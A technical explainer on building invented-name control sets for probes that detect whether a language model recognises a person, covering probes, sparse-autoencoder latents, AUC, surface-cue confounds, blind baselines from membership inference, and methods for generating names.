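# Building invented-name control sets for probes that test whether a language model recognises a person

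## What a recognition probe measures and why it needs names nobody knows

An entity-recognition probe uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether the model recognises the person, place or work named in a text. The probe is a small classifier or sometimes a single direction in activation space. Researchers build these probes because language models readily make up facts about subjects they haven't learned about, and a probe could flag the risk before the answer appears. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) applies related linear probes to long answers, flagging fabricated names, dates and citations token by token.

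A recognition probe learns from examples of two classes, known names and unknown names. The known class is easy to fill with celebrities. The unknown class needs names about which the model has learned nothing, but for most models nobody outside the developer can search the training data to find them. Many researchers therefore invent names. An invented name is a full personal name that a researcher composes and intends to refer to nobody the model has learned about. The control set is the list of invented names that the researcher compares with the celebrity names. If the invented names are longer or more oddly spelled than the celebrity names, the probe can learn to detect that difference instead, and its score may not measure recognition.

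### Tokens, layers and the last token of a name

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Names vary a good deal in how many tokens they take. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of four Polish models, counted 2 to 8 tokens per athlete's name under one tokenizer and 4 to 11 for the same names under another.

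The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes attention as the component that moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) as the one that processes information within each position. Each component adds its output to a running vector at that position, called the residual stream. Gemma 2 2B, the small open Google model used in much of the work below, has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token, according to *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026). Such numbers, at any point inside the model, are called activations.

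In models of this type, each position can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left. The model cannot tell Michael Jordan from any other Michael at the token "Michael", because the whole name is first available at its last token. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that early attention heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads carry attributes such as the sport or the team from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) likewise found that a linear classifier can tell entities apart almost completely from early-layer representations. Most studies therefore read the residual stream at the last token of the name.

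A rare string can produce unusual activations at this position simply because its tokens are rare, regardless of what the model knows. Brzezinka therefore took the main readings several tokens later, at the end of the question.

### Probes, latents and AUC

A linear probe computes a weighted sum. For an activation vector $x$ the score is

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that known names score high and unknown names low. The weights define a direction in the activation space, and the score measures how far along it a name lies.

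The usual measure of success is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUROC). It equals the chance that the probe scores a random celebrity name above a random invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If three celebrities score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three invented names score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the celebrity scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

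A probe with a couple of thousand weights, trained on fewer than a hundred names, can find a direction that separates almost any two lists, so only names left out of training can test it. Even on those names, an AUC of 0.5 may be too low a baseline for chance. Brzezinka shuffled the labels of 84 athletes' names, reran the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layer, and repeated this a thousand times. The 95th percentile of the resulting AUCs was between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the model.

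A sparse autoencoder takes another route to a direction. It is a separate network that learns, without any labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

$$x \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j .$$

Each entry $j$ is a latent, with a direction $d_j$ and an activation $a_j(x)$ that is zero for most inputs. In the version Ferrando and colleagues used, the activation is a linear score that is set to zero below a learned threshold and left unchanged above it. A latent can therefore serve as a probe without being trained to recognise entities. The researcher searches the trained dictionary for latents that track recognition.

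### The search for recognition latents

Ferrando and colleagues (ICLR 2025) carried out that search with public dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. From Wikidata, they took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, along with facts about each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. They then prompted the model to supply these facts by completing sentences. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

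For each latent $j$ in each layer, they computed the share of known entities on which it was active at the last token, $f_j^{\text{known}}$, and the corresponding share of unknown entities, $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$. The separation scores are the differences:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}, \qquad s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}} .$$

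A latent active on 80% of known and 10% of unknown players would have a known score of 0.70. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. To find latents that were not specific to one entity type, the researchers ranked them by their lowest score across the four types. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text. They kept the top latent for known entities and the top one for unknown entities, at layers 13 and 15.

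Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested these two latents on 800 entities from the held-out part of the dataset, which the search never saw. They measured AUCs of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. Both latents carry a real signal, but these AUCs are well below the near-perfect figures that trained probes reach on celebrities against invented names.

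To test for causation as well as correlation, Ferrando and colleagues steered the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction to the residual stream at the name's last token and at the tokens that close the question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity latent pushed the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to almost 100% refusals. The known-entity latent lowered refusals slightly, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights cut them sharply. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers turned up the known-entity latent.

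The added vectors were about twice the length of the residual stream, and Che and Li showed that this size matters. They reproduced the steering effect (abstention on 400 unknown-entity questions rose from 33% to 79%), but when they set the unknown-entity latent to a high value from its natural range, abstention changed by only 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The latent distinguishes known from unknown entities, but it is much less certain that it affects whether the model answers, and a probe's AUC provides no evidence about that.

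A further check of what the latents track used 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of them and the known-entity latent on 6%; in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 76% and 13.4%. The researchers concede that some titles may still overlap with older text. The check is still valuable because it uses release dates, rather than the model's own answers, to decide what is unknown. This method is harder to apply to people, because the name of someone who became famous last month may have appeared on web pages for thirty years.

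The second check tested whether the latents merely register improbable tokens. Across a large sample of web text, their activity barely correlated with how well the model had predicted the token (0.067 at most). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on roughly one token in 200, and a latent that is inactive nearly everywhere can hardly correlate strongly with anything across all tokens. A test within names alone would be more relevant to anyone building a control set.

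The unknown class consists mainly of real entities that the model fails on. One is the player Leo Barnhorst, whose birthplace Gemma 2 2B gave as Berlin. The paper's illustrations feature made-up items (Wilson Brown, "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men", the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine"), so a reader who remembers them may wrongly think the experiment mostly used invented names.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

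Lindsey and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied the same question by examining the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight model. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret and closely related to sparse-autoencoder latents, and traced which features drive which others on a given prompt.

The researchers use Michael Batkin as their unknown person. The model writes "Pickleball" when it continues a text about the sport he plays, but when it answers as an assistant, it replies with an apology that it can find no record of him. The tracing points to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to switch on for any question put to the assistant. A group of unknown-name features strengthens them, and takes input from the tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a generic feature for first names. The researchers infer that the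 unknown-name features are also active by default whenever a name appears. For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the default ones, and the model answers "Basketball". Interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

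If the account is right, the model treats a name as unfamiliar unless something in the model recognises it, so an invented name should be the clearest example of an unfamiliar one. The generic first-name feature also suggests that this circuit responds only to strings that look like names, so random letters would make a poor control.

The researchers report that turning up the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and that the interventions that worked were strong compared with the features' normal activity. They take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. The features nearer the answer also respond to things besides the name. According to a later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, role-playing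 as a child raises an "I don't know" feature even though the model knows the answer.

One of their failures matters for labelling. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he did not write, and several known-entity features were weakly active. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language summary, offers the explanation that the model can recognise a name without knowing anything else about the person, and that recognition alone may switch off the default refusal.

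### Labelling by failure and labelling by invention

Ferrando and colleagues put real entities in the unknown class when the model answered wrongly about them. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) takes the same approach to single facts, using the model's output probabilities to sort them into 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten ones for Gemma 2 2B. The names are real, the labels are specific to the model being tested, and the procedure runs automatically over thousands of entities.

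The label is noisy, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. If a model knows nothing about a player but has a 10% chance of guessing each of three attributes correctly, it will get two or more right in 2.8% of cases, and the player will be wrongly labelled known. Another 24.3% of cases will be discarded, and 72.9% will be correctly labelled unknown. A model that recognises a player but recalls each attribute only half the time will miss all three in 12.5% of cases, and the player will be wrongly labelled unknown. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to be independent of the name, because a surname can suggest a likely birthplace.

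A model can recognise a name and still fail to recall a given fact about the person. If the test asked only for paper titles, Karpathy would be labelled unknown. Under a strict judge that required five correct answers out of five, Brzezinka's smallest model passed on none of 42 famous athletes, including the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Labelling by that standard would have put all 42 in the unknown class, yet a linear probe on the model's activations separated them from 42 fabricated athletes with an AUC of 0.991.

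Researchers who invent the unknown names don't need to quiz the model to find out which names it doesn't recognise. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, built a benchmark of synthetic entities, designed to be unknown to the model, for 15 kinds of relation. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses Ferrando and colleagues' procedure but fills the unknown class with synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez". With invented names, the label doesn't depend on which facts the researcher asked about, and the researcher can use one list for many models and make each name resemble a particular celebrity's.

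That freedom is also a risk, because whoever composes the names decides, knowingly or not, how they differ from real ones. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented entities, 50 of each, including the invented country Norlandia. A linear probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. But the length of the entity token's input vector, which is fixed before the model computes anything, was enough to separate them with 83% accuracy. One attention head also distinguished common from obscure real entities (AUC 0.993), so the odd names cannot explain all of the results.

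An invented name may belong to a real person, or the model may treat it as real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a check for both: a web search for every made-up entity, then a test of whether the model rates it as more likely unreal than real. The second step removed five entities from the full collection, four of them made up. This step makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes them depend partly on the model's judgement. A probe will look better on the filtered list because the invented names that the model took for real have been removed.

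Brzezinka compares the two kinds of unknown name most directly, using 42 famous, 42 obscure but real, and 42 fabricated athletes. Across the four models, probes separated famous from obscure athletes at 0.998 to 1.000, without using any invented names. But using real names doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because under one of the two tokenizers the number of tokens alone separated these two groups at 0.694. Probes also separated obscure from fabricated athletes at 0.819 to 0.913, above the 0.72 to 0.74 that shuffled labels produced in samples of the same size. If the models were equally ignorant of both groups and the names were equally natural, the scores should have been close to those from shuffled labels. Either the models had learned a little about some of the lower-league athletes, or something in the fabricated names distinguished them from real ones, and Brzezinka's data are not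 enough to determine how much each contributed.

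## How mismatched names let a probe succeed without reading knowledge

The labels used to train a recognition probe record only which list each name came from, not what the model knows, so training will use any difference between the lists that shows up in the activations.

### A probe fits whatever separates the lists

Suppose the activation vector at a name's last token is a sum of four parts:

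$$x = m + k\,u + c\,v + \varepsilon .$$

Here $m$ is common to all names, $k$ is 1 if the model knows the person and 0 if it doesn't, and $c$ is 1 if the name has some surface property, such as having at most three tokens. The directions $u$ and $v$ are where those two facts show up in the activations, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. Real activations are messier, but this is enough to show the problem. The simplest probe takes as its weights the average celebrity vector minus the average invented-name vector. If $\varepsilon$ averages out, that gives

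$$w = (\bar k_C - \bar k_I)\,u + (\bar c_C - \bar c_I)\,v ,$$

where the bars are averages over the celebrity list $C$ and the invented list $I$. If the surface property is equally common in both lists, the second term vanishes and the probe reads only knowledge. If the model recognises none of the celebrities, the first term vanishes, but the probe can still score well above chance on the second. Usually both terms are present, and the AUC does not reveal how much each contributes. Other fitting methods, such as logistic regression, weight the two terms differently, but none has any reason to ignore a reliable cue.

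This problem arises only if activations carry string properties in a form that a linear probe can read, and there is good evidence that they do. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear classifiers that predict the input token from the activations at each layer. They do worst in roughly the middle half of the network, which is also where Ferrando and colleagues found their best recognition latents. That is only mildly reassuring, because a probe doesn't have to identify the token and may only need to distinguish long names from short ones.

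*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for the names of real people. The task was to decide whether two names belong to the same person. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.925 for 120 held-out people. A classifier that used only five measurements of the two strings, such as shared characters and relative length, reached 0.933. The researchers then rebuilt the different-person pairs so that their spellings were about as similar as those of the same-person pairs, and refitted both classifiers. The string classifier fell to 0.796, while the probe fell only to 0.908. This second comparison showed that the activations contained something beyond the five measurements, which the first could not show. However, a close match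 was possible for only 144 of the 601 pairs, and the researchers note that subtler spelling signals or plain familiarity could explain the probe's remaining lead.

Another approach is to make the cues misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B got 94.0% right, and three classifiers given only the text got 83% to 86%. On 220 requests worded to suggest the wrong answer, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5% and the text classifiers' accuracy fell to between 36% and 39%. The probe seems to have relied partly on wording and partly on something else, although the misleading requests may also have been harder in other ways.

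### The cues in a careless list

A list of celebrities and a list of names that someone made up in an afternoon are likely to differ in several of these ways:

- Celebrity names may take fewer tokens. Tokenizers tend to keep frequent strings whole, and a surname can be frequent in text because one person who has it is famous.
- Invented names may contain rarer tokens, even when the number of tokens is the same.
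- Made-up surnames may contain letter sequences that real surnames seldom have. "Michael Joordan", one of the illustrations in the work of Ferrando and colleagues, is unknown and misspelled at once, so a latent that detected misspellings would respond to it too.
- The names may come from different parts of the world. Celebrity lists from English-language sources lean heavily towards some origins, while a researcher inventing names may aim for an even spread.
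- The share of men and women may differ.
- First names go in and out of fashion. A celebrity list may include a Humphrey and an Audrey, while the invented list has first names that are popular now.
- Some celebrities go by a single name (Pelé, Madonna) or a stage name (Lady Gaga). An invented full name always has at least two words and seldom looks like a stage name.

The skews in origin and gender can be large. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether image generators have memorised people's faces, takes its public figures from English Wikipedia. Of its 1,269 people, 757 are men and 938 are White. If a researcher used that list as the known class and drew the invented names evenly from five continents, the probe could use a name's origin as an easy cue to its class.

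Using a language model to generate the invented names adds another cue, because models reuse the same names. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reports the results of asking several Claude models, 30 times each, for a biography of a fictional expert. The name "Elena Vasquez" appeared in 66% of the answers from one 2025 version of Claude Sonnet and in 6% to 30% of those from the other versions. Even with exact duplicates removed, a probe could still learn that a name containing "Elena" or "Vasquez" is probably invented.

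### How small cues add up to a high AUC

The figures in this subsection are illustrative and don't come from any real list. Suppose 80% of the celebrity names and 30% of the invented names have at most three tokens. The rule "short names are celebrities" gives each name one of two scores. If we draw one name from each list, the celebrity's is short and the invented one long in $0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$ of cases. Both are short in 24% and both long in 14%, and AUC counts these ties as half. The result is

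$$0.56 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.24 + 0.14) = 0.75 .$$

If a yes-or-no cue is present in a share $p$ of celebrity names and a smaller share $q$ of invented names, a probe that uses only that cue has an AUC of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p-q)$. For example, if three-quarters of the celebrity names looked European and only a fifth of the invented ones did, this cue alone would give an AUC of about 0.78.

With a second cue that is as strong as the first and independent of it within each list, we can score each name by how many of the two celebrity-like properties it has.

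| Celebrity-like properties | Celebrity names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 9% |
| 1 | 32% | 42% |
| 0 | 4% | 49% |

The celebrity name scores higher in 73.9% of pairs and ties in 21.2%, so the AUC is $0.739 + 0.106$, or about 0.85. A third such cue would raise it to 0.90. Ten weaker, independent cues, each present in 60% of one list and 40% of the other, give an AUC of only 0.60 individually but 0.81 together.

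Real cues overlap. Names with more tokens also tend to have rarer tokens, and if the second cue simply repeated the first, the AUC would stay at 0.75. Still, two or three cues of this size would be enough to produce the AUCs of 0.82 to 0.91 that Brzezinka found between obscure and fabricated athletes. An AUC in this range is therefore weak evidence of knowledge on its own, although such cues may not have produced Brzezinka's results.

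### Why random labels do not catch the problem

Researchers had worried about what probes learn well before anyone looked for recognition latents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe reveals what a model represents or simply learns the task itself. They studied ELMo, a language model of the time, with probes that predict a word's part of speech. For comparison they built a control task, in which every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which label. They called the difference in accuracy selectivity:

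$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but it also learned 92.8% of the random labels, which reduced its selectivity to 4.5. Restricting the network to ten hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the network often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. They suspected that it was combining spelling-like markers that the linear probe couldn't combine.

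Later work questioned what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so the score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

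The more basic problem for a control set of names is that random labels remove the link between label and token count, along with the link between label and what the model knows. When a coin toss decides which names count as "known", short names are equally common in both classes, so token count no longer predicts the label. The control task therefore can't show that token count predicted the original labels.

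Selectivity is even less informative when the test names are all new to the probe, as they should be. A probe can't have memorised the random label of a name it has never seen, so it gets about 50% right on the control task, and selectivity equals accuracy minus 50 points. The three-token rule correctly classifies about 80% of the celebrities and 70% of the invented names, so its overall accuracy is 75% and its selectivity is 25 points. If every celebrity name were short and every invented name long, a probe that read only length would reach the maximum selectivity of 50 points. Brzezinka's shuffled labels have the same limitation, because they account for chance but not for a real difference between the lists.

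When a cue is correlated with the true label, high selectivity does not imply that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign of this.

### Blind baselines in membership inference

The closest documented case of this mistake comes from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Texts that were in the data, called members, correspond to the celebrity names, and texts that were not, called non-members, correspond to the invented names. Researchers often have to assemble the non-members after training, because few developers set aside a random sample of the data beforehand.

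Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets that other researchers had used to test membership inference attacks. For each dataset, they built a "blind" attack that uses only the text and never queries the model. Such an attack should do no better than guessing on a fair dataset, but the blind attacks beat the best published attack on all eight.

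The best known of these datasets is WikiMIA. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. Das and colleagues first wrote a rule that calls a text a member if the latest date it mentions is before 2023. With the error rate on non-members held to 5%, the rule caught 52.3% of members, against 43.2% for the best published attack. A bag-of-words classifier, which looks at which words occur but not at their order, caught 94.7%. The results for five of the eight datasets, with the percentages showing the share of members caught at the stated error rate, were:

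| Dataset | Difference between members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Pages from before 2017; pages from 2023 onwards | Caught at 5% error | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised; books from 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, adjacent months | Papers from February 2023; papers from March 2023 | Caught at 1% error | 2.5% | 2.7% |
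| LAION-MI | English captions; captions translated into English | Caught at 1% error | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added to the site before and after February 2019 | Caught at 1% error | 18.8% | 55.1% |

LAION-MI should worry anyone who builds a control set, because its creators tried hard to match the two classes. They applied the same image filter to both, translated the foreign captions, trained a classifier to tell the classes apart and kept the examples that were hard to classify. The classes then looked alike on average, but a few member captions contained stray Cyrillic letters or non-breaking spaces. The translation software almost never produced these characters, so the blind attack could use them to identify members. In the Gutenberg data, the creators had matched the books' publication years, but the site's standard preface had changed in small ways, such as links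 that ended in .html instead of .htm.

A successful blind attack shows that a dataset can't demonstrate leakage from the model, but it doesn't prove that the published attacks relied on dates or file endings. Testing that requires removing these differences and rerunning the attacks, which researchers have since done.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates seen from unseen texts by their order in training. Developers shuffle the texts before training, so those before and after a given step are random draws from the same pool, and a copy of the model saved at that step has seen only the earlier ones. On Pythia, a family of open research models, blind classifiers scored AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505. Six published attacks scored 0.487 to 0.513, none significantly above chance. One of them, Min-K%++, had reached 0.839 on WikiMIA. The models were different, so the comparison isn't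 exact, but it strongly suggests that most of the earlier score came from the dates.

Some attacks still work after members and non-members are matched. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the OLMo 2 models for members that resembled their non-members in quality, date and word frequencies. The blind AUC averaged 0.50, and the best attacks still reached 0.68. When the researchers replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, the AUCs of individual attacks rose or fell by as much as 0.42. On a set of web pages about mathematics, for example, the mismatch added 0.29 to the AUC of an attack based on how well the model predicts the text, and took 0.31 off the AUC of a similar attack that also accounts for how compressible the text is. A mismatch between name lists could likewise hide recognition as well as imitate it, at least for a score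 fixed in advance, such as the activation of a sparse-autoencoder latent. Hidden recognition is less of a risk with a trained probe, because the probe learns whether the cue goes with real or invented names.

The closest work to recognition probes is an activation probe for membership that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, which Braun discusses in *Excess Separability* (2026). The probe scored 0.698 on WikiMIA. It scored 0.540 and 0.519 on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions once or twice, with both classes taken from the same dataset. One or two exposures may leave little to detect, so the difference in dates between WikiMIA's classes may not explain the whole drop. Braun proposes a requirement for the comparison set that also applies to names: if the model had learned none of the items, someone who saw only the text should be unable to guess which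 set an item came from.

Braun also tried to correct for surface differences statistically instead of removing them. The size of the correction varied between runs by 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test's own chance fluctuations. When Braun allowed for this variation, the only significant result went from $p = 0.0075$ to $p = 0.0745$. This is a good reason to match the names before training a probe rather than trying to subtract the mismatch afterwards.

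Cleaning only one of the lists can create a new mismatch. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which researchers removed non-members that overlapped with the training data. A bag-of-words classifier then told some of the resulting sets apart with an AUC of up to 0.86. Deleting invented names that turn out to belong to real people also filters only one list, and the remaining names may be odder than the deleted ones.

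*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges the date problem in WikiMIA but uses the dataset anyway, because there are few alternatives for closed models whose training data is secret. Researchers who invent names have less excuse for using a flawed list, since they can always write a better one.

### What the gap over a baseline measures

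Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) also used a blind baseline in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the question and how much from the model. They gave the questions to sBERT, a separate model with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. On the ParaRel dataset of factual questions, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.826 without access to Llama's activations, while a probe on those activations reached 0.888. Much of the shared success came from subject matter, because Llama was reliably good on some topics and bad on others. When the test questions came from topics absent from training, the sBERT classifier fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703, which about doubled the probe's lead.

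Seo and colleagues treat that lead as the contribution of the model's self-awareness. The lead is reasonable evidence of self-awareness, but it doesn't measure the size of the contribution, because AUCs don't add. In the illustration above, two equally strong cues each gave 0.75 alone and about 0.85 together. If one of them had been knowledge, subtracting the other's score would have put its contribution at about 0.10, although alone it scored 0.25 above chance. The higher the baseline, the less knowledge can add to the score, so a small gap on badly matched lists could mean either that the probe reads little knowledge or that the lists were too easy to separate.

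The outside model must also have learned nothing about what is being tested. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a second model that never trained on the data being tested, and counts as signal only the accuracy above that model's. Such a model is hard to find for celebrities, because even a small language model may have learned something about Michael Jordan. Its score would then include some of the knowledge it is supposed to exclude.

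### When the model itself uses the cue

One objection is that some of these cues may be part of recognition. A model might treat a name as unfamiliar partly because its tokens are rare or its spelling is odd. A probe that detects the odd spelling would then be detecting part of how the model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and matching the lists on spelling would remove some of what the researcher wants to study.

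This is a fair point if two things are true. First, the model's behaviour has to change with the cue while its knowledge stays the same. For instance, it should decline more questions about oddly named strangers than about plainly named ones. Second, that change has to run through the direction the probe reads. Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku offers some support, because a generic feature for first names feeds the unknown-name features. At least one property of the string therefore contributes to the mechanism. Steering experiments are of limited help because if a direction mixes knowledge with a surface cue, as $w$ does above, adding it to the activations changes both at once, and a rise in refusals doesn't show which caused it.

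If both conditions hold, the researcher can say that the probe detects how familiar a name seems to the model, but not that it detects whether the model has learned anything about the person. The difference matters for a famous person with an unusual name, such as the basketball player Giannis Antetokounmpo, and for an invented person with an ordinary one, such as Wilson Brown. A probe that relied on the three-token rule would probably get both wrong. On a list where every name had three tokens or fewer, its AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. A hallucination warning built on this probe would miss unknown people with ordinary names, the cases it is meant to catch.

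Even if a probe read real knowledge, its warning would still be unreliable. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Detection methods performed poorly on false answers that came from the same recall process as correct ones, and those errors were more common on popular topics. So a probe may correctly detect that the model knows a celebrity, and the model may still get a fact about that celebrity wrong.

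## Four ways to generate invented names

Researchers can recombine real given names and surnames, alter celebrities' names slightly, build new surnames from letters or syllables, or ask a language model for names. All four methods depend on the celebrity list, because the invented names have to resemble the names on it. Each method tends to produce a different kind of mismatch with that list.

### Choosing the celebrities

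The researcher first needs a measure of fame. Pantheon 2020 is a ready-made list of about 48,000 people who were alive when it was compiled and had Wikipedia biographies in at least 15 languages. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports a search for these names in a large collection of images and captions from the web. Donald Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as anyone else's, so a list with a single threshold still includes people whose fame differs widely.

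*NAMESAKES* measures fame as $f = \log v$, where $v is the number of views of the person's English Wikipedia page. Shakira scores 11.5, or about 99,000 views. The businessman Remo Ruffini scores 2.3, or about 10 views, the fewest the researchers accepted. A random sample of biographies would contain hardly any stars, so the researchers divided the range of $f$ into bins and drew the same number of people from each. For a recognition probe, the known class should consist mostly of stars, with a few people from each lower bin to check whether the probe's score rises with fame.

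The page views in *NAMESAKES* date from 1 January 2026. A short window inflates the counts of people who are in the news, so a longer one is safer. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda et al., 2026) used totals for all of 2024.

Fame is only a rough guide to what a model knows. Nishida and colleagues counted how often Pythia 12B's training text mentions each of a large set of people, places and other entities. The logarithm of that count correlated at only 0.22 with the model's accuracy on questions about them. It is therefore worth asking the tested model a few easy questions about each celebrity and dropping anyone it plainly doesn't know.

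The list also needs a rule for unusual name forms. Replacing a mononym with a birth name, such as Pelé with Edson Arantes do Nascimento, could make a model fail to recognise a celebrity it would otherwise recognise. Nishida and colleagues found that models often lose access to a fact when the name changes. Pythia 12B gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in the name, the model got one right and the other wrong in 23.7% of cases.

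The simplest rule is to keep only people who are best known by a given name and a surname. This excludes Pelé, Lady Gaga and 50 Cent. The Pantheon search also left out 50 Cent because his name has another use. Names with initials need to be either excluded too or equally common in both lists, with the same punctuation. Pythia gave the same answer for "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee", but a tokenizer may split them differently.

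### Recombining real given names and surnames

To recombine names, the researcher draws a given name and a surname from separate lists of real names and discards any combination that matches a known person. Software can do most of this. Faker, a widely used Python library, produces names in the style of a chosen country. According to *Modular Techniques for Synthetic Long-Context Data Generation in Language Model Training* (2025), its French setting may return "Élodie Moreau" and its Indian English setting "Ananya Sharma". The French setting may also return "Monsieur Dupont", so the researcher has to remove titles. *FAME* (2025), a collection of fictional people for testing whether models can unlearn facts, uses Faker for its names because language models tend to pick common values when they can choose freely.

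The parts of a combined name sound natural only if the source lists contain natural names. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) names its fictional people by combining entries from fixed lists, and the given names include Aberdeen, Belvedere, Cassiopeia and Chalcedony. Such names are useful for teaching a model facts about people who are unlikely to exist, but in a control set they would be easy to tell from the names of celebrities.

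A stricter version recombines the celebrities' own names, so Jodie Foster and Idris Elba become "Jodie Elba" and "Idris Foster". If the researcher does this for the whole list, every given name and surname occurs as often among the invented names as among the real ones. No given name or surname can then indicate the class by itself, however rare its tokens or unusual its spelling, and the average name length is also the same. A probe could still use mismatched pairings, such as a Korean given name with an Irish surname, so it is better to shuffle within groups of similar origin.

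Recombined names look natural because their parts are in ordinary use, but for the same reason the full name often already belongs to a real person. Idris Foster, for example, was a Welsh scholar who held the chair of Celtic at Oxford.

A less obvious weakness is that part of a name can evoke a famous bearer. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, prompted language models with a given name and examined the next word they predicted. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, continued "Donald" with "Trump" with a probability of 70.8% with no other context, and 99.0% when the sentence began as a report from CNN. Even after "I want to introduce you to my best friend", the probability was 34.1%. Donald was the fifteenth most common male name in the 1990 US census, so having many ordinary bearers doesn't prevent the association. Context can also change which person a name evokes. "Marco"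 led to "Rubio" in the news sentence and to "Polo" in one about a biography.

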